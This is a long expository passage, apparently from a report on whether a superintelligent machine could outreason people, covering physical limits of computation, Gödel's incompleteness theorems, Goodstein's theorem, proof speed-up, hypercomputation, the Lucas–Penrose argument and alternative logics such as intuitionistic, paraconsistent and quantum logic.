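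Machines also have physical limits: they produce heat, and their signals can't travel faster than light, which covers only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If a computer three kilometres wide does a billion steps a second, it does at least 10,000 steps in the time a signal takes to cross it. Such a machine would have to divide its work among parts that rarely exchange data, which suits some problems much better than others.

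Christiano thinks that with unlimited computing power, there would be a best way to pursue any given goal. But finding it would probably involve simulating every universe the machine might be in. He guesses that the time needed would grow double-exponentially, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 16 when *n* is 2, 65,536 when *n* is 4, and a 78-digit number when *n* is 8. No physical machine could do this calculation for any realistic goal.

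Computing power also can't make up for missing measurements. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the quantity itself in about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely gains only another ten days. Sotala accepts that such limits prevent a machine from planning for everything in advance, but argues that it could still outperform people by responding better as events unfold. A chess master, for example, beats a novice without foreseeing the whole game from the first move.

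## Can one reasoner prove or compute what another never could?

Some statements can't be proved without stronger principles, however fast or clever the reasoner is. For example, the general statement about sums of odd numbers couldn't be proved without induction. One formal system is stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and more. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems which imply that no consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic is the strongest.

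### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel's first theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete.

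The theorem needs each of its conditions. In classical logic, an inconsistent system is complete but useless, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The system must also be formal, so that a procedure can recognise its axioms. Taking all true statements about whole numbers as axioms would give a complete theory, but nobody could check proofs in it. The required arithmetic consists of only a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication. Without multiplication the theorem fails, since the theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete. The theorem also holds for some systems that reject proof by contradiction, so changing the logic does not easily avoid it.

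Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave each symbol a number and combined these into a single number for every statement and every proof, much as a computer stores text as zeros and ones. Because proofs can be checked mechanically, a system *F* can work out by arithmetic whether any particular number *p* codes a proof of statement number *s*. Gödel then constructed a statement *G* for which *F* proves this equivalence: *G* is true if and only if no number codes a proof of *G*.

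Suppose *F* proved *G*. Some number would then code the proof, and *F* could prove this by calculation. By the equivalence, *F* would then also prove the denial of *G*, so it would be inconsistent. If *F* is consistent, then, it can't prove *G*, and *G* is true. *F* can't prove the denial of *G* either, unless it proves something false about numbers. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a different statement that *F* can neither prove nor refute if it is consistent.

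The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. *F* can carry out most of the argument just given, so it proves "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which is impossible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that some truths have no proof at all. Anyone can add *G* to *F* as an axiom, and the new system proves *G* in one line, though it has an unprovable statement of its own. Standard set theory (ZFC) has more than enough axioms for all ordinary mathematics, but it can't prove some true statements about whole numbers. A reasoner who accepted a suitable further axiom could prove some of them.

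### A fact about numbers that needs infinity

*G* is an artificial statement, but some natural ones are also out of reach, such as a theorem Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on.

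If the starting number is 3, which is 2 + 1, replacing the 2 by a 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. Replacing this 3 by a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. The number is now smaller than the base, so there is nothing left to replace, and it falls by one at each step. The full sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The Goodstein sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. It keeps growing for an enormous time, but it too reaches zero, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches zero.

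To see why, suppose someone must give away one silver coin each day. When the silver runs out, they can change a gold coin into as many silver coins as they like, but they can never change silver back into gold. They can make the coins last as long as they choose, but not forever, because the gold eventually runs out. In a Goodstein sequence, the higher powers are like gold. Changing the base makes them larger, but repeatedly subtracting 1 eventually breaks one up into lower powers.

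Mathematicians make this exact with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every whole number, and ω + 1 comes next. If we replace the base with ω at each stage, the sequence starting from 3 has the ranks ω + 1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0. Each step changes the base, which doesn't change the rank, and then subtracts 1, which lowers it. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so the sequence must end.

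Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers, has axioms for addition and multiplication, and for induction on every property its language can express. For any single starting number, such as 3, it can prove that the sequence reaches zero. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that it can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that the sequence reaches zero from every starting number. The ranks for all starting numbers form an ordering too long for its induction. If it could prove the theorem, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

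Peano arithmetic is as strong as ZFC without the axiom that an infinite set exists. A reasoner who accepts infinite sets can therefore prove a fact about finite numbers that a reasoner confined to Peano arithmetic cannot prove, even with unlimited time.

### Proofs too long for the universe

Stronger principles can also shorten the proofs of statements that a weaker system already proves. First-order arithmetic applies "all" and "some" only to numbers. Second-order arithmetic also applies them to sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic to sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel announced in 1936 that each step up greatly shortens some proofs. For infinitely many statements that both systems prove, the shortest proof in the lower system takes more than 10ⁿ steps, where *n* is the number of steps in the shortest proof in the higher one. The same is true if any other computable function replaces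 10ⁿ.

Gödel published no proof of the result. Others proved it for length measured in symbols, as *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) recounts. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps, the measure Gödel used.

A simple example of speed-up is the statement that *F* proves no contradiction in fewer than *n* symbols. *F* can prove this for each *n*, but the length of its shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. If that power is a hundredth and *n* is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, the proof needs at least 10 to the power of 10⁹⁸ symbols. A system that takes *F*'s consistency as an axiom can prove the same statement in a few lines, because if *F* proves no contradiction at all, it proves none in fewer than *n* symbols.

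The philosopher George Boolos gave a more concrete example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It uses a function *f* that takes two numbers and grows very fast, as the table shows. Values in the first row are twice *x*, and every row starts with 2. Each remaining value equals the *k*th value in the row above, where *k* is the number to its left. For example, *f*(3, 2) is 4, so *f*(3, 3) is the fourth value in the second row, which is 16.

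| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(1, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *f*(2, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| *f*(3, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| *f*(4, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | A stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), equals 65,536. A stack of five equals a number with 19,729 digits.

Boolos's premises are the rules for *f* and two facts about a property *D*: the number 1 has it, and whenever a number has it, so does the next. He concludes that *f*(5, 5) has it too. This is obviously right, since *D* passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on. But a first-order proof has to go through these steps more or less one at a time. Boolos proved that in a standard first-order system, any proof contains at least as many symbols as the last entry in the table, *f*(4, 4). *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes him as saying that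 no "actual or conceivable creature or device" could ever write such a proof down.

In second-order logic, the proof takes a page or two. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, for each number in it, the next number. Let *N* be the set of everything that belongs to all inductive sets. *N* is inductive, so it contains 5. An induction on *x*, with another on *y* inside it, shows that *f*(*x*, *y*) is in *N* whenever *x* and *y* are, so *f*(5, 5) is in *N*. By the premises, the things with property *D* form an inductive set. That set includes all of *N*, so *f*(5, 5) has property *D*.

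The definition of *N* refers to all sets of a certain kind, which first-order logic cannot do. It also relies on the comprehension principle, that for every property the language can express there is a set of the things that have it. A reasoner who accepted only first-order steps would agree with the conclusion if they saw the whole proof, but nobody could ever show it to them.

People use such shortcuts in everyday life. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, imagines 100 people who each live in one of 99 houses. Anyone can see that at least two people share a house. Ketland estimates that the shortest proof in first-order logic, from premises that don't mention numbers, would need more than 100 million symbols. His desktop computer took 21 minutes to prove a version of the problem with the size set at seven. Boolos concluded that standard first-order systems are a poor model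 of how people recognise that one thing follows from another.

Researchers have since checked Boolos's short proof by computer several times. Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown did so in 2007 with two proof assistants, programs that verify proofs written by people. Ketland later used a third, Isabelle, and divided the argument into small lemmas.

Computers have also found most of the proof themselves. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave several automatic provers the premises and two definitions, one for inductive sets and another that combined *N* with *f*. The fastest prover found the necessary lemmas and finished in 13.8 seconds. With a single combined definition, it needed 0.3 seconds. Without either definition, none of the provers found the proof. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes such programs' methods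 for introducing helpful concepts as far too weak in general. These programs search by fixed rules, so the result is little evidence about language models, which learn from proofs that people have written.

Savings on this scale seem to be rare. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) examines lemmas in mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and finds that 74 per cent of their uses organise a proof without making it shorter. It also describes an earlier example from Boolos in which lemmas turn an impossibly long proof into a short one without any stronger principle. So we couldn't tell from proof length alone whether the better of two machines had stronger principles or better methods.

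### Can a machine keep climbing?

Since every consistent system with enough arithmetic can be extended to a stronger one, a machine might seem able to improve its mathematics without end just by adding axioms. It could start with Peano arithmetic and add a reflection principle, which says that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. According to *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014), a consistent system can't prove even the weakest form of reflection for itself, so the new system is stronger. The machine can then add reflection for the new system, and so on. After infinitely many stages, it can combine all the axioms so far into stage ω and continue with stage ω + 1.

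Turing studied such series in 1939 under the name of ordinal logics. He proved that whenever all numbers have some property that a computer can check, some version of the series proves this by stage ω + 1 (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). He conjectured that the same method could reach every truth of arithmetic, perhaps at a later stage. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that Turing's method can't do this, but that it can if each step adds a somewhat stronger form of reflection.

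To combine infinitely many stages, the machine needs a program that lists their axioms. Two programs for the same stage can produce systems of different strength, and nobody knows which program to choose.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, gives a simplified example. Consider a program that lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, after each one, tests the next even number. If it finds a counterexample, it adds the axiom 0 = 1. If the conjecture is true, the program lists only the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If we then add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "the system that this program lists is consistent", we can prove the conjecture in a few lines, because a counterexample would make that system inconsistent. But to know that the program never adds 0 = 1, we would already have to know that the conjecture is true.

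Pakhomov and colleagues say that Turing's and Feferman's proofs rely on definitions of this kind. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Feferman himself emphasised that results like his have limited significance for what we can know. He also proved that some routes through the stages reach every truth of arithmetic, but nobody can define such a route in the language of arithmetic, or even in a considerably richer one. No program can follow one either, because it would then list a complete, consistent set of theorems, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

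Even adding the axiom that a system is consistent requires trust in that system, and its consistency alone isn't enough. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't refute the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom produces a consistent system, *B*. Since *B* contains Peano arithmetic and proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it also proves that *B* is inconsistent. If a machine that uses *B* then adds the true axiom "*B* is consistent", it has a contradiction. Before adding such an axiom, the machine needs reason to believe that its theorems are true, and it can't get this from the system itself.

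This problem arises in software. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, used Isabelle to verify a copy of its own kind of logic. Isabelle could verify the copy if the copy had no axiom of infinity. When the copy included that axiom, Isabelle could verify it only after they extended Isabelle with a large universe of sets. Anyone who doubted the original logic would have at least as much reason to doubt the extension.

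Some people doubt much weaker principles. Mathematicians usually prove by a simple induction that powers such as 2^65536 are natural numbers, but Isles (1992), in *What Evidence is There That 2^65536 is a Natural Number?*, suspects that this proof is subtly circular. Few mathematicians share this worry, but someone who did would think Boolos's short proof rests on an unjustified assumption, and no calculation could settle the dispute.

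### What advantage would the machine keep?

People can adopt a new axiom as easily as a machine can, because an axiom is a sentence. Set theorists have studied axioms far stronger than ZFC for decades.

The machine could still be better at choosing axioms. If a proposed axiom implied that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, the machine could search for one among trillions of candidates. Finding a solution would refute the axiom, while passing many such tests would give it some support. The machine might also notice that one axiom solves many old problems naturally. These would be advantages in resources and methods, and people without the same abilities could benefit from the results, provided they had good reason to trust the machine.

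Gödel made a similar distinction in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces. He asked how quickly the best possible machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of *n* symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², he wrote, a machine could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, "except for the setting up of axioms". One could choose *n* large enough that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

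Gödel thought it quite possible that a machine could quickly tell whether any given statement has a reasonably short proof. Buss argues that no machine can do this quickly in every case. He assumes that discovering mathematical truths is hard for people and computers even when they work together, and part of that difficulty is telling whether a statement has a reasonably short proof. Most researchers suspect the same, but his argument doesn't prove it.

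*From AGI to ASI* mentions candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that AI systems produced in 2026. Even a correct refutation wouldn't show that Gödel's fast machine exists, because the time needed could still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

### Could anything compute what no computer can?

The advantages described so far all belong to machines that an ordinary computer can imitate. A machine that did something no program can do would have a different kind of advantage, since a person with a pencil couldn't reproduce its work even in unlimited time.

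The best-known task that no program can do is the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Turing's work of 1936 showed that it is unsolvable. If a program called Tester could solve it, someone could use Tester to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Tester to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, Contrary runs for ever, and if it doesn't, Contrary halts. When given its own text, Contrary would therefore run for ever if it halts, and halt if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so Tester cannot exist.

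In his 1939 paper Turing also imagined a machine with an "oracle", a device that simply supplies the answers to questions that no program can answer. With an oracle for the halting problem, Goldbach's conjecture would be easy. One would write a program that searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one, then ask the oracle whether it halts. A machine with this oracle could compute everything that we can and more. But the argument about Contrary applies to such machines as well, so they couldn't solve their own halting problem and would need a second, stronger oracle. There is no top here either. (AIXI, which is also uncomputable, would need outside help of this sort.)

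Several researchers have proposed physical devices for "hypercomputation", which means computing what no Turing machine can. One device would take a second for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before, so it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. Its 144th step would have to take less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds, in which light travels far less than the width of a proton. Other proposals use a spacetime in which an observer receives signals from a computer that runs forever, or a neural network whose connections have infinitely precise strengths.

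The logician Martin Davis criticised such proposals in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), pointing out that the neural networks produce uncomputable results only because their designers assume uncomputable numbers at the start. Suppose the strength of one connection is a decimal whose *n*th digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A device that could read every digit would solve the halting problem, but only by looking up answers already stored in that number. Nobody knows how to make such a connection, and no physical measurement has infinitely many reliable digits.

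Testing the device would not prove that it worked, either. Even after a million correct answers, it might be an ordinary computer that had them stored, since a program can store any finite list of answers. We could confirm that a program halts by running it until it stopped, but if the device answered that a program never halts, we might have no way to check.

Quantum computers also can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) argue this in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, based on limits to how much information a finite space can hold and how much anyone can extract from a quantum state. Quantum computers may solve certain problems exponentially faster, but they still can't solve the halting problem. The case against hypercomputation depends on current physics and isn't a mathematical proof, but nobody has built a device that gives a reason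 to doubt it.

### Do human minds already surpass every machine?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds to be superior to machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. In their argument, if a machine produced exactly the mathematical statements that a certain person can prove, it would correspond to a formal system, which has a statement *G* that it can't prove. The person could follow Gödel's reasoning to see that *G* is true, and so prove something the machine can't. The same reasoning would apply to any machine.

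The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the person knows only that if the system is consistent, then *G* is true, and the system can prove that too. To know that *G* itself is true, the person would have to know that the system is consistent. If the system describes everything that their own brain can prove, it might be far too complicated for them to tell. Introspection isn't a reliable way to find out either. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, was confident enough in his axioms to build arithmetic on them, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that they led to a contradiction.

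C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence that amounts to "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but everyone else can see that it is true and assert it consistently. This shows only that Lucas is in the wrong position to assert that particular sentence, not that other people have a higher form of reason.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and looked for it in an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity. Grabowska and Gunia find no evidence that mind or intelligence depends on quantum effects.

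Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, the starting point of Raatikainen's *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. He meant an idealised mind that has unlimited time and makes no careless mistakes.

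One of these must hold if everything that such a mind could prove is true. If no machine can produce exactly the statements the mind could prove, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, those statements correspond to a consistent formal system, and the system's statement *G* is true but the mind can't prove it. The mind can't prove the denial of *G* either, because the denial is false. It can therefore never settle *G*, which can be rewritten as a statement that a particular equation has no whole-number solution. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

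The philosopher Peter Koellner made the argument precise in two 2018 papers by stating rules for truth, for provability in a given system and for what the idealised mind can prove. Under these rules, Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem, but Lucas's argument and Penrose's original argument both fail. Koellner draws on earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson. Reinhardt showed that an idealised mathematician can't know that any particular machine produces exactly what she can prove. Carlson showed that she can know, without contradiction, that some such machine exists. She might therefore know that she is a machine, as long as she doesn't know which one. Lucas and Penrose need to rule out both possibilities, but Gödel's theorem rules out only the first.

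If the idealised human mind matches some machine, another machine can surpass it. This second machine would use the same system plus an axiom stating that the system is consistent. It would prove everything that people could ever prove, and also the statement *G*, which they could not. People could adopt the new axiom too, but they could never prove it. If the idealised mind instead surpasses every machine, actual machines could still outperform actual mathematicians at nearly everything, because mathematicians make mistakes and have only a few decades to work.

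## Could there be a different logic that is better than ours?

A machine that adds axioms to its mathematics can still draw conclusions from them by the rules people use, whereas a machine with a different logic would change those rules. Logicians have built many alternatives to classical logic, but it is less clear what would make one of them better, or whether there could be a logic that people couldn't recognise as one.

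### Three logics that reject a classical rule

Intuitionistic logic grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer in the early twentieth century. It rejects the law of excluded middle, "P or not P". An intuitionist asserts "P or Q" only if she can prove one of the two or has a method guaranteed to do so. Nobody has such a method for deciding whether the digits of pi contain a run of a million sevens, so she won't assert that they either do or don't.

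This affects real proofs. A number is irrational if no fraction equals it, as with √2. To show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, let *r* be √2 to the power √2. If *r* is rational, it is an example. If *r* is irrational, then *r* to the power √2 is an example, because it equals 2. A classical mathematician accepts this proof, but an intuitionist objects that it doesn't show which of the two examples works. She would accept a different proof, which shows that √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 (the exponent that turns 2 into 9) equals 3.

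Paraconsistent logic rejects the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a hospital database contains both "this patient is allergic to penicillin" and "this patient is not allergic to penicillin". In classical logic, the first entry implies that either she is allergic or Paris is in Spain. The second entry rules out the allergy, so Paris is in Spain. Paraconsistent logicians usually reject the last step. If "she is allergic" could be both true and false, it could make the either-or statement true even though Paris is not in Spain. The philosopher Graham Priest thinks that some contradictions really are true. His best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true.

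Quantum logic rejects the distributive law, which lets us infer "either P and Q, or P and R" from "P, and either Q or R". By this law, a Dane who is either a doctor or a lawyer is either a Danish doctor or a Danish lawyer. But in quantum mechanics, no particle is in a state with both an exact position and an exact momentum. Putnam's *How to Think Quantum-Logically* describes a particle named Oscar. In quantum logic, Oscar has a position and Oscar has a momentum, but there is no pair of a position and a momentum that Oscar has together. Similarly, Oscar can have a certain exact momentum and be in either the left or the right half of a box, even though "Oscar has that momentum and is in the left half" and "Oscar has that momentum and is in the right half" are both false.

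### Would a better logic prove more?

Classical logic can prove everything that these logics, in their standard forms, can prove from the same premises. Each of them allows some classical inferences but not others.

Classical logic also leaves little room for extra rules. In 1921 the logician Emil Post proved that adding any new general law to the part that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if" makes everything provable. For example, suppose we adopt the form of the invalid ferry argument, "if P then Q; Q; so P", as a rule. Let P be "it is raining and it is not raining" and Q be "it is raining or it is not raining". Classical logic already proves both "if P then Q" and Q, so the new rule gives us P, a contradiction from which everything follows.

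Gödel proved in 1929 that the standard rules of first-order logic, which deals with arguments using "all" and "some", are complete. This means that the rules can prove any conclusion that is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true, which is a different sense of "complete" from the one used for theories of arithmetic. A machine with strange rules might reach such conclusions much sooner, but each would also have an ordinary proof, even if it was too long for anyone to write. If the machine drew any other first-order conclusion, then by classical standards its premises could be true while its conclusion was false.

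A weaker logic can still lead to results that classical mathematics doesn't have, because it allows premises that would cause a contradiction in classical logic. For example, some intuitionists accept an axiom that every function from whole numbers to whole numbers is computable. Classical mathematicians can refute this with the function that gives 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that doesn't. But to show that this function has a value for every program, they assume that each program either halts or doesn't, which is an instance of excluded middle.

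A logic could also be better without proving more, if it led from true premises to false conclusions less often. If Priest is right that some contradictions are true, classical logic is badly wrong, because its rule that anything follows from a contradiction lets it derive every falsehood. If he is wrong, that rule does no harm, and he gives up useful inferences without any benefit. The two sides therefore need to settle whether any contradictions are true, but they disagree about which arguments about this are valid.

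It is easier to judge whether a logic suits a particular purpose. A programmer may prefer intuitionistic logic because a proof that something exists can serve as instructions for finding it. A hospital may prefer a paraconsistent logic so that a contradiction caused by one faulty record doesn't imply every possible claim about every patient. Preferring either logic for these purposes doesn't show that classical logic is false.

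### Can experiments refute a law of logic?

In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed another standard for judging a logic: how well it fits with the rest of science. He argued that no statement is immune to revision, and that giving up the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics would be no different in principle from replacing Ptolemy's astronomy with Kepler's. Putnam developed this idea in "Is Logic Empirical?" (1968) and concluded that "logic is, in a certain sense, a natural science" (quoted in *Only if Quanta had Logic*).

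Putnam argued by analogy with geometry. It once seemed self-evident that a traveller who keeps going straight can't return to the starting point, but modern physics allows space to be curved so that this happens. He thought that quantum mechanics gave a similar reason to drop the distributive law, and that doing so would remove the theory's paradoxes. According to *Is logic empirical?* (Bacciagaluppi, 2013), most of the debate until the early 1980s was about this last claim and ended with the conclusion that Putnam was mistaken.

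Physicists can also use the mathematics of quantum logic without changing their own logic. *Quantum Logic and Meaning* contrasts Putnam's position with this modest one, which holds that the new structures give insight into physics but don't replace any classical law. In *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*, Drozdowska accepts most of the criticism of Putnam but thinks one can still treat the failure of the distributive law for quantum propositions as an empirical discovery that matters for logic.

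*Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (Boghossian and Wright, 2024) raises two objections to testing logic in this way. One is that we also use logic to reason about imaginary situations in which the laws of physics fail, so its success in describing the actual world is odd evidence for it.

The other is about how such a test would work. Suppose a theory leads to a false prediction, and a scientist blames a rule of inference, R. She has to show that the prediction follows from the theory with the help of R. If her argument for this also relies on R, doubting R undermines her case against it. Putnam's defenders can reply that his change is too small to cause this problem. *Quantum logic and logical schizophrenia* argues that a believer in quantum logic may still reason classically about familiar matters, including which logic is true.

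Priest and the philosopher Timothy Williamson both hold that we should choose a logic much as scientists choose a theory, by weighing its simplicity, its strength and how well it accounts for what we know. Priest chooses a paraconsistent logic because it handles the paradoxes of truth, while Williamson chooses classical logic because it is simple and strong and giving it up would weaken the rest of science. Their shared method can't settle the disagreement unless they agree on how much each advantage counts.

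Quine later argued in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that someone who denies a basic classical law has only changed the subject. If someone insists that it is both raining and not raining, we should suspect that they use "not" in an unusual sense. Intuitionists do seem to mean something different. If "P or not P" means that we can either prove P or show that it leads to an absurdity, a classical mathematician won't assert it for every P either. Gödel showed in 1933 how to translate classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic so that every theorem remains a theorem, roughly by replacing "P or Q" with "P and Q are not both false".

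Quine accepted that people might have good reasons to change the subject by giving logical words new meanings. A better logic would then be a better set of concepts, like a better definition of "force", and this report would count it under better methods. Boghossian and Wright consider this possibility for "if" and "all" but doubt that the comparison with geometry works. We can study a geometry as pure mathematics and separately ask whether it describes physical space, but they don't think we can separate a logic from its application in the same way.

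JC Beall and Greg Restall argue in *Logical Pluralism* (2006) that several logics are correct. They define an argument as valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, and point out that "case" can mean several things. If cases are complete and consistent worlds, we get classical logic. If they are stages in the construction of a proof, which may leave questions open, we get intuitionistic logic. If they include inconsistent situations, we get paraconsistent logic.

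Critics of pluralism ask what to believe when an argument has true premises and is valid in one of these logics but not in another. If the actual world is complete and consistent, a classically valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion. Classical logic then seems the best of the three for someone who only wants truths about that world. The other two would still be better for those who want a construction or have to work with contradictory information.

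### Why telling someone a rule may not help

A reasoner with good grounds for changing its logic would also have to be able to change it. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise shows why this is difficult. Achilles starts from the premises that (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He concludes that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other.

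The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows, so Achilles asks him to accept another premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, but not that Z follows from A, B and C. Achilles then needs a premise D to connect these three with Z, then a premise E, and so on forever. The usual moral is that a rule of inference isn't just another premise, and that at some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion.

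The philosopher Saul Kripke used this lesson against Quine and Putnam in a 1974 lecture, published in the journal *Mind* only in 2024. Romina Padró named the difficulty the adoption problem. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, she defines adopting a principle as accepting it and then starting to infer by it because one has accepted it.

Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) discuss Kripke's example of a man who doesn't see that a universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes that all ravens are black, but he can't infer that a raven locked away out of sight is black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the man takes his word for it. But this principle is itself a universal statement. To apply it to the ravens, he has to infer that it holds for the statement about ravens, which is the kind of step he can't take.

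The same problem arises for modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". We explain the rule by saying that if someone has premises of this form, they may draw the conclusion. To act on this explanation, the learner must already be able to use "if".

Boghossian and Wright object that this argument assumes people can follow a rule only by inferring from it what to do. If that were true of rules of inference, every inference would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever complete one. A tennis player who has decided to run to the net after her first serve but stay back after her second can do so without deducing at each serve what her decision requires. Perhaps the man could follow Kripke's rule in the same way.

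But they think a problem about meaning remains. They use Padró's character Harry, who has some grasp of "all". He can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he doesn't infer instances from universal statements. Any rule we give him will contain "all" or a word like it, and he will understand that word in his own way. If his understanding already commits him to inferring instances, the rule only restates that commitment. If it doesn't, he won't understand the rule as an instruction to infer them.

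Harry might still learn the inference in some other way. Marrero and Roitman (2022) argue that people can acquire some unadoptable principles by immersion. According to an abstract in *2024 Spring Meeting of the Association for Symbolic Logic* (Artemov, 2024), Corine Besson and Anandi Hattiangadi go further, holding that the ability to make particular inferences comes before the ability to follow any general rule. An engineer could also give a machine a new inference pattern by changing its program, without explaining the pattern to it. The adoption problem therefore suggests that a machine couldn't acquire some logics just by reading their rules and deciding to follow them, but it doesn't prevent a machine from having a different logic.

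It may also be impossible to have a good reason for abandoning certain rules. Suppose Harry has learned modus ponens and now concludes, "If I stop using modus ponens, my theory will work better." To act on this conclusion, he has to apply an "if", so he relies on the rule he means to give up. Boghossian and Wright accept that he could restrict the rule, for instance to cases where P is not itself an "if" statement. But the restricted rule would still be general, and he would have to apply it whenever its conditions were met. They conclude that some form of modus ponens, and some form of the inference from "all" to an instance, must survive any rational revision.

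This protects much less than all of classical logic. A mathematician can stop relying on excluded middle without learning a new inference, and still reason from "all" and "if". Cohnitz and Nicolai hold that even Quine could accept that people can't adopt their basic reasoning skills. Fiore's *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show* (2022) also argues that Kripke's conclusion about revising logic doesn't follow.

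An abstract published by the Saul Kripke Center describes a search for the minimal logic that anyone needs in order to adopt new rules. The speaker concludes that it contains some classical rules, but only in restricted form. It also contains rules for moving from a statement to the claim that it is true, and back. In classical logic, these rules lead to a contradiction when applied to "This sentence is not true". If the speaker is right, this minimal logic is incompatible with classical logic.

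### Beings whose laws of thought contradict ours

People invented all these rivals to classical logic and can discuss them, but a superior mind might have a logic that we couldn't understand at all. René Descartes thought this was possible in principle. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) discusses letters in which he wrote that God could have made contradictory statements true together. Descartes thought we can know this even though we can't understand how, just as we can touch a mountain but can't put our arms around it. He thought it would be rash to treat the limits of our imagination as limits on what God can do.

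In 1893, Frege criticised logicians who treated the laws of logic as facts about human psychology. If they were right, beings with different minds could have different laws. Frege imagined meeting beings who reject a law such as "every object is identical with itself". His opponents could say only that one law holds for us and another for them. Frege would call the beings' rejection of the law "a hitherto unknown type of madness", and would ask who was right. His opponents couldn't ask this without admitting that there are laws of truth as well as laws of psychology.

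Conant draws out a dilemma for anyone who believes in these logical aliens. If their judgements conflict with ours, they must deny what we assert. Denial is a logical relation, so we would be crediting them with at least some of our logic. If their utterances are merely different from ours, they disagree with us no more than two cows disagree when they moo differently, and we would have no reason to think they were reasoning at all.

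Conant thinks we would be making the same mistake if we concluded from this that illogical thought is impossible. To understand that conclusion, we would have to know what illogical thought would be, and the argument was meant to show that nobody has given these words a meaning. If so, the conclusion is as empty as its denial. Conant finds this view in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and in Putnam's later work. Putnam first held that any law of logic might be revised. He then made an exception for at least one, the law that not every statement is both true and false. Finally he decided that the question of whether such a law could be revised had no clear sense.

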